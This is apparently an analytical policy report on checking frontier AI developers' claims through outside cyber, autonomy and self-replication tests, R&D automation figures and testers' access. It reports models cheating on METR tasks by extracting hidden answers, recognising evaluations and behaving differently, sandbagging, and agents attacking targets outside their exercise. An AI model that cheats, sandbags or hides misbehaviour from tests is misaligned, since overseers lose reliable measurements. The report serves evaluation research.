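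A model can still cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI staff check the transcripts of the institute's published capability tests by hand, and to their knowledge cheating hasn't inflated any of the results. That is reassuring about AISI's scores, although staff may have missed some cases.

Outside testers still need developers' help, because companies usually release their best models with filters that block dangerous requests. AISI switches off the cyber filters and gives models access to the open internet, to match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI described these conditions after agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company's outside cyber testers also get models with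 reduced safeguards. AISI's results are therefore mostly class 3, and they show how much a model could help someone who got past its filters, which is more than it would help an ordinary customer.

### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI has 96 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and it uses 70 of them to compare models over several years. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these 70 by the experience a person would need. There are 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with over ten years' experience.

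AISI reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Real attacks require many such skills in sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment.

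The table shows the results that AISI had published by May 2026.

| Model | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower"? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Yes, in 3 of 10 attempts |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. Ten attempts per version are too few to tell whether the later version's six successes, against three for the first, reflect a real improvement. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing, a gap of three or more would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The later version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, is better evidence that it was stronger.

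Long chains of steps also make small improvements look dramatic. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at about 96% of individual steps will finish three times in ten, and one that succeeds at about 98% will finish six times in ten. Real ranges are less regular, since models tend to get stuck in particular places. Still, a model that was nearly reliable enough can go from never finishing to finishing often without getting much better at any one step.

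The results also depend on spending. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit. An attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI, which is far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost. A criminal group could easily afford more attempts, or longer ones, than AISI made.

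### What the simulated networks leave out

These two ranges are easier to attack than most networks an attacker would target. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

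Irregular's results suggest that these omissions matter. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on almost every kind of task. The exception was "evasion" (presumably avoiding detection), where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Ranges with no defenders barely test this ability, so their results could make progress towards real attacks look faster than it is.

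The first version of Mythos Preview didn't finish the "Cooling Tower" range, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment. A public assessment would have been wrong to cite the result as a sign that industrial systems were safe. The later version finished the range within weeks.

AISI said in the spring that it was building harder tests with active defences. Such tests are closer to a real attack, but they are still simulations. On a real network, people can change the defences during an attack.

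Two of AISI's other results from 2026 concern different questions. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI's September tests of Astra measured how often the model attacked targets outside its assigned exercise, which reflects behaviour more than skill.

### Why eight months became 4.7

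AISI also measures how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon from how its success rate changes with task length, then calculates how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

The Trends Report of December 2025 put the doubling time at roughly eight months. In the main text, AISI called this an "estimated upper bound", meaning it could be shorter. AISI left those words out of the executive summary, so anyone who read only the summary probably took eight months as its best guess.

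AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time for task length to 4.7 months in February 2026 and published the new figure in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With a doubling time of eight months, task length grows about 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold in one year and about 34-fold in two.

Part of the change, which AISI describes as an acceleration, probably comes from the choice of period. The new estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared. The Trends Report describes growth since early 2023, so its estimate seems to include an earlier, slower period. AISI also switched from tasks that models complete half the time to tasks they complete 80% of the time, but this can't explain the revision, because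 the earlier estimate was eight months at both success rates.

The measurements have become somewhat better. The Trends Report relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, but AISI has now timed experts on over a third of the tasks. AISI also checked whether any one model was responsible for the new trend by leaving out models one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

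AISI compared its result with METR's data on software tasks, which give a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The agreement supports AISI's estimate because METR used different tasks. The support is weaker than fully independent studies would provide, because AISI took its method from METR and both organisations test leading models from the same few companies.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a new trend, and its short tasks are too easy to show which. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

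That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what AISI allows on the ranges. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable but makes the individual figures too low. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, and a government that treated this as the model's maximum would underestimate it. The doubling time is more useful, at least until AISI has longer tasks.

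### Do the tests confirm what developers claimed?

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. AISI's evaluation supports this claim only in part, although the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that it "backs up" the claim. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. But AISI's ranges contain flaws that the designers put there, so they don't measure how well the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. That part of Anthropic's claim is still easier to check than most self-reports, because the companies and volunteers who maintain the software can confirm whether a reported flaw is real.

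In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a decision it made as a precaution. AISI's short tasks put GPT-5.3-Codex among the most capable models of that month, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful. But AISI compared models with one another and with human experience levels, not with OpenAI's threshold, so its tests did not measure whether the model had reached High.

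The same tests show that the label means little by itself. According to AISI, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released at the same time, was about as capable as GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has no "High" label from OpenAI because it isn't OpenAI's model. An official who compared only the labels could conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex was more dangerous. Later models are also hard to compare with the evidence behind OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI has retired the tests it used to assess High, which had become too easy.

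OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. Irregular ran the outside test described in the cyber chapter of the model's system card and has published the results itself, so a government can now cite them as class 3 evidence instead of relying on OpenAI's summary.

Irregular's main test uses current software and hardware without planted flaws, so it is more realistic than a range in that respect. Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. These results confirm OpenAI's claim that Astra was a large improvement on Sol.

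The difficulty labels are less convincing. They are predictions, and both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The seven "elite" challenges do seem harder, though. If Astra had the same 39% chance of solving each of them as it had with the hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time.

Irregular's results don't confirm that Astra reached Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break into a common browser's software, but one of the browser's main protections was switched off.

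OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own test Astra defeated the official release of a browser, and a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results don't necessarily conflict with Irregular's, because Irregular may have given the model less time or computing power. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents, and the browser attack took 41 hours in total. OpenAI has withheld the products' names to protect their users, but it reported the flaws to the maintainers, who can judge whether they were real. Until the maintainers publicly confirm the flaws, the strongest evidence for the Critical classification is class 1.

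Even if AISI had run every test, the classification would be OpenAI's judgement, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and decides whether a model has met it. AISI could report how many systems Astra broke into and which defences those systems had.

Anthropic's later system cards combine outside and internal tests. Anthropic says the card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's range tests and five of the company's own evaluations. One of the five is CyScenarioBench, which Irregular also used on Astra. A CyScenarioBench score is class 3 when Irregular runs the test and publishes the result, but class 1 when Anthropic runs it on its own model. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released. That claim is plausible but rests on Anthropic's internal tests.

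### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Outside tests can do little to check claims about past attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work. The 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated the figure and attributed it to "one AI developer". Anthropic held the records of the attacker's requests to its models. A victim could confirm a break-in from its own logs, but those logs wouldn't show how much of the work a person had done. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a few human decisions about whom to attack and what to steal might matter more than thousands of automated steps.

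AISI's tests provide only indirect evidence about the campaign. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks and seldom got past the first stage of an earlier range. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because AISI's models worked with minimal human oversight, while the attacker could step in whenever a model got stuck. Mythos Preview's results a few months later made a highly automated attack more believable, but they can't establish what an older model did in this campaign. The 80–90% figure is still class 1 evidence from a single source. An outside body could check it only if Anthropic shared its records, ideally together with the victims' logs.

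## Which claims about autonomy, AI research and model use can outsiders check?

Outsiders can give a model tasks and measure what it does on its own. They find it much harder to tell how much of a company's research its models do, or how attached people become to a chatbot, because the company holds the records.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how often the model completes each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

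The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

METR's horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which makes it easy to confuse the horizon with the time a model can keep running. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against this mistake.

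Public assessments, including those by Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel, usually cite the trend in horizons. AISI cites METR's research as a sign that horizons are also growing in mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming. Citing the trend is sensible because the doubling time would be the same even if METR's tasks made every model look twice as capable as it is. AISI's own software tests also support the trend. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time.

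Published doubling times go out of date, though. Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months, based on growth since 2019. Globaia, which charts published data on AI, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tasks are now too short for the best models, and METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating has also made lower estimates doubtful. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

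METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating as success gave over 270 hours.

The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the result as much as about 19 months of progress would, at a doubling time of 129 days. The range is wide because the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of those tasks when it left out the cheating attempts.

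A government that needs one number should probably use 11.3 hours, because METR scored earlier models by the same rule. That puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. But the rule counts cheating as failure, and a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may well be too low. Counting cheating as success may well give too high a figure, because finding the answer is much easier than working it out. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

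METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion is class 3 evidence, since METR reached and published it, but some of the evidence behind it is class 1.

### Could a model copy itself?

The tasks in AISI's self-replication tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

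AISI tests the skills for self-replication separately, but a real attempt would need them in sequence, so a model that scores 60% would succeed in far fewer than six attempts out of ten. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, for example, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Even that is too high, because models are best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggle to install themselves on the new machines and stay there.

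AISI says that its tasks are simplified, that a model in real conditions would also have to avoid detection, and that current models are unlikely to succeed in those conditions. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A public assessment that quotes the rise from 5% to 60% without these caveats would make the danger seem much more immediate than AISI believes it is.

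AISI's figures are particularly useful because developers have less reason to publish their own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists autonomous replication among its "research categories", for which the company was still developing tests. OpenAI therefore had no High or Critical threshold for it, and no decision to explain in a system card. Other testers can run the benchmark on any model they can access, because it is public.

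### When a model notices the test

Developers and outsiders agree that models can often tell when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports in its latest system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research had already found signs of it in about half of its samples from GPT-6 Astra. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. AISI searched its own test records for sandbagging and found a few cases in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

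It is much less clear how far this distorts the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it does not identify as tests, and never in those it does. If it identifies half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If a later version identifies 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%. The company could then report a tenfold improvement, although the model misbehaves as often as before in real use.

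This also affects how governments should interpret better test results. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment were fairly overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sound, but it means that a better result no longer clearly counts in a developer's favour. METR says that a traditional test before release can't settle the question, and that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

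Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly, or "sandbag". AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, although it hasn't caught one doing so unprompted. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged in OpenAI's biology tests, where scores barely rose. He may be right, but the model may not have improved much at biology. Either way, evaluation awareness is another reason to be careful with low scores.

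Evaluation awareness affects both developers' and outsiders' tests, but developers can partly work around it by examining what models do in ordinary use or by replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work. A replay is probably harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario is. A developer's own records may therefore be better evidence of how a model behaves than an independent test, even though nobody else can check them.

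### How much of its own research does Claude do?

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. It reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May 2026.

This figure measures Claude's share of the code, which doesn't determine how much Claude speeds up the work. Claude's share would be 80% if Anthropic's engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, making total output five times as large, but it would also be 80% if the engineers wrote a fifth of what they used to and Claude made up the difference, leaving total output unchanged. The figure also doesn't account for how important or difficult the code is.

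In September Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. The company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, on a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works without any human involvement). At level 4, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5.

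Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, then compared them with ratings by staff. Globaia reports that Claude's rating matched the staff rating exactly 59% of the time and was within one level of it 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

A one-level error is enough to move a task between "collaborates" (level 3) and "leads", so the 26% could be quite inaccurate despite the 97% figure. The rise from 1% in March to 26% in August is more convincing, because rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large change if Anthropic used the same method each month. The index is still class 1 evidence because, although Epoch AI designed the scale, Anthropic chose the tasks, held the records and built the model that did the rating.

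News reports made Claude's role sound larger than it is. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* used "driven by" to describe work that Claude does on request, under a person's supervision.

### Has the pace of research doubled?

AI doing a large share of the research work doesn't necessarily make progress faster, so Anthropic also estimates the speed-up. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

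From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers well-defined tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers it very uncertain and says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

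The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Globaia reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the calculation without scores for those models.

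METR's "twice as fast" compares the pace of progress with the past, whereas Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" compares it with what Anthropic's staff could do without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in August may therefore have been literally true.

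METR nonetheless says the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could say this because it had seen a private version and other unpublished data. A government that had read only the public version could not have known this. It is one of the few cases in which an outsider has publicly corrected the overall impression given by a developer's risk report.

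METR's estimate could also be wrong. When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, which would make its progress look faster than the field's. Or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower.

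Other researchers can't easily settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Globaia. No outsider has therefore confirmed Anthropic's figure that 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July.

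### What staff believe about their own productivity

Staff surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

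Researchers disagree about how to convert staff productivity gains into overall progress. For Mythos, Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times what it observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double once AI made researchers' work about five times as fast. If that guess is right, a real 12-fold gain would have pushed progress well beyond twice its old pace. METR's estimate that progress is at about twice its old pace suggests that staff are overestimating their gains, that the guess is wrong, or both.

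METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It said that the staff survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are generally bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely.

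### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The Critical threshold requires fully automated AI research, or months of progress at several times the 2024 rate.

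Mowshowitz quotes the card's description of five tests that OpenAI ran. In one, the model gets code and records from failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify what went wrong. In another, it has to write a small program that runs faster than an existing version on an OpenAI chip. The other three involve reducing the training time of a small language model, improving an existing one through further training, and building a model for a machine-learning competition.

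Outsiders could run tests much like the last three on the released model. They can't repeat the first without OpenAI's records of its failed experiments. More importantly, none of the five tests measures how much GPT-6.2 Astra helps OpenAI's researchers, which is the criterion for High. OpenAI had to judge that, and Mowshowitz thinks the tests are adequate only when combined with experience from internal use.

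The decision is class 1, but it is more credible than most self-reports because OpenAI had little to gain from a High classification, which brings extra safeguards and scrutiny. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach the threshold, so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

Anthropic has a comparable threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's report and the company's policy. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

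### What outside data can add

Outsiders track the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and came well before Claude led any measurable share of Anthropic's research. Progress can therefore speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research.

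These series can show a government that progress has accelerated, but they can't show why. They also leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, a government still has to rely on the companies or someone they have given access.

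### Emotional use and emotional attachment

OpenAI's and AISI's figures on emotional use of AI measure different things. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, from its usage data, that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year.

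OpenAI counted signs of attachment in conversations, while AISI counted people who said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. That could include someone who asked for advice once after a bad day. The figures also cover different periods. Only 8% of AISI's respondents used AI in this way every week, and 4% daily. AISI asked about all AI products and included people who never use AI, whereas OpenAI's figure covers only its own users.

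The weekly figures are the most comparable. If 8% of ChatGPT's users turned to it for emotional reasons each week and 0.15% showed heightened attachment, then about one in 50 of those who came for emotional reasons would be attached. That is quite plausible, so both figures could be right. A public assessment would exaggerate the problem if it used the 33% as a measure of dependence, and understate it if it used the 0.15% to show that few people rely on AI emotionally. Even 0.15% is a lot of people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

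Another polling organisation could repeat AISI's survey, although respondents may forget what they did or be embarrassed to admit it. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its estimate, which depends on how the company defines attachment and how accurately it detects the signs. OpenAI could make the figure easier to check by letting outside researchers classify a sample of conversations, with the users' consent.

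AISI has also looked for direct signs of dependence by studying Reddit posts written when an AI companion service stopped working. During one outage, hourly posts in a community of more than two million people rose to over 30 times the usual number, from about 33 to roughly a thousand. Many described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and disturbed sleep. This is class 5 evidence and closer to what OpenAI was trying to measure. But a thousand posts is few for a community of that size, and they came only from people who cared enough to write.

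### The claims by source class

| Claim | Who measured or rated it | Source class |
|---|---|---|
| The length of task that models can complete has doubled every 129 days since 2023 | METR | 3 or 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | METR | 3 |
| Success on self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% | AISI | Mostly 3 |
| Models can often tell that they are being tested | OpenAI, Apollo Research, METR and AISI | 1, 2 and 3 |
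| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026 | Claude, with checks by Anthropic's staff | 1 |
| AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research in August 2026 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | METR, largely from Anthropic's data | 3, resting on 1 |
| Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024 | Epoch AI and METR | 3 or 4 |
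| GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for AI self-improvement | OpenAI | 1 |
| 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment | OpenAI | 1 |
| 33% of people in the UK used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | AISI | 5 |

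## How independent is outside testing?

In most outside testing of leading models, testers reach their own conclusions, sometimes unwelcome ones, but developers supply the models and records and often have a say in what becomes public. For example, Anthropic showed METR the private version of its risk report, which allowed METR to say that the public version understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI.

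### What testers need from developers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change that. AISI tests under voluntary agreements. It says developers give it API access, which means it sends requests over the internet to a model that usually runs on the developer's computers. The developer supplies a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and may go on training the model after the test, so AISI has to trust that customers will get something similar.

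Testers also need more access than an ordinary customer has. Besides testing a version without the usual filters, they would ideally fine-tune the model, since further training can remove its habit of refusing or bring out skills it doesn't show when simply asked. A spy agency that stole the model could also fine-tune it. AISI often lacks this access, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate models. Testers can't fine-tune a closed model without the developer's consent, so more money and staff wouldn't solve the problem.

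A short testing period has a similar effect. AISI used the programming test SWE-bench to compare models in a basic scaffold with agents that used the best scaffolds outsiders had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in a basic scaffold typically did worse than the best agent built on the previous generation of models, although AISI's latest tests suggest that the gap is closing. People need time to build good scaffolds, and Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A test just before release may therefore miss abilities that users find a few months later.

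All these limits tend to make a model look less capable than it is. When a developer and an outside tester both find that a model is below a threshold, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have missed the same ability.

### Who decides what gets published?

In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Answering for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said it gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI has or is testing, because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. So if AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it never had the model, hasn't finished testing it or can't release the results.

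The government hasn't applied this policy evenly, and officials seem more willing to name models when the news is good. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received "both Mythos and Fable" before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, when asked about a different model that AISI hadn't received, the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra.

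METR's reports show the terms it works under. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, opens by saying that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". OpenAI could therefore remove material, but METR could tell readers when the removal mattered. In METR's later work on Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and readers know this only because METR was free to say so.

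The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't seem to have published a comparable statement of its terms. It didn't need permission to publish its DeepSeek evaluation because it had downloaded the models. With closed American models, outsiders can't tell how much a company may withhold or delay.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI announced in April 2024 that the UK and US institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. But in June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

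Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it for testing before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

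AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne's committee about the matter that month. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, his letter stated that Anthropic had "made clear" at the release of Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the US had access. This confirms that AISI didn't have the model, but the passage gives no reason. Relations were already strained when de Zoete wrote. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained that AISI took almost two months to respond to his request for a meeting and then proposed a date when MPs were away.

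De Zoete also wrote that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", citing GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Testing Astra helps a government judge what the best models can do, but it is a poor substitute for testing how Anthropic's model behaves or how well Anthropic's safeguards work.

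On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan reports that the official also gave "Because they're American companies" as a reason.

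A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The UK government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The following day Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, said at Imperial College London that the government had worked with the US and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By saying "retain", he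 avoided admitting that AISI had lost any access. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

| Claim | Who made it | Did anyone confirm it on the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 at its release | The Financial Times | Yes, AISI |
| The White House asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI | Politico, from unnamed sources | No |
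| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico, which said Anthropic appeared to have agreed | No |
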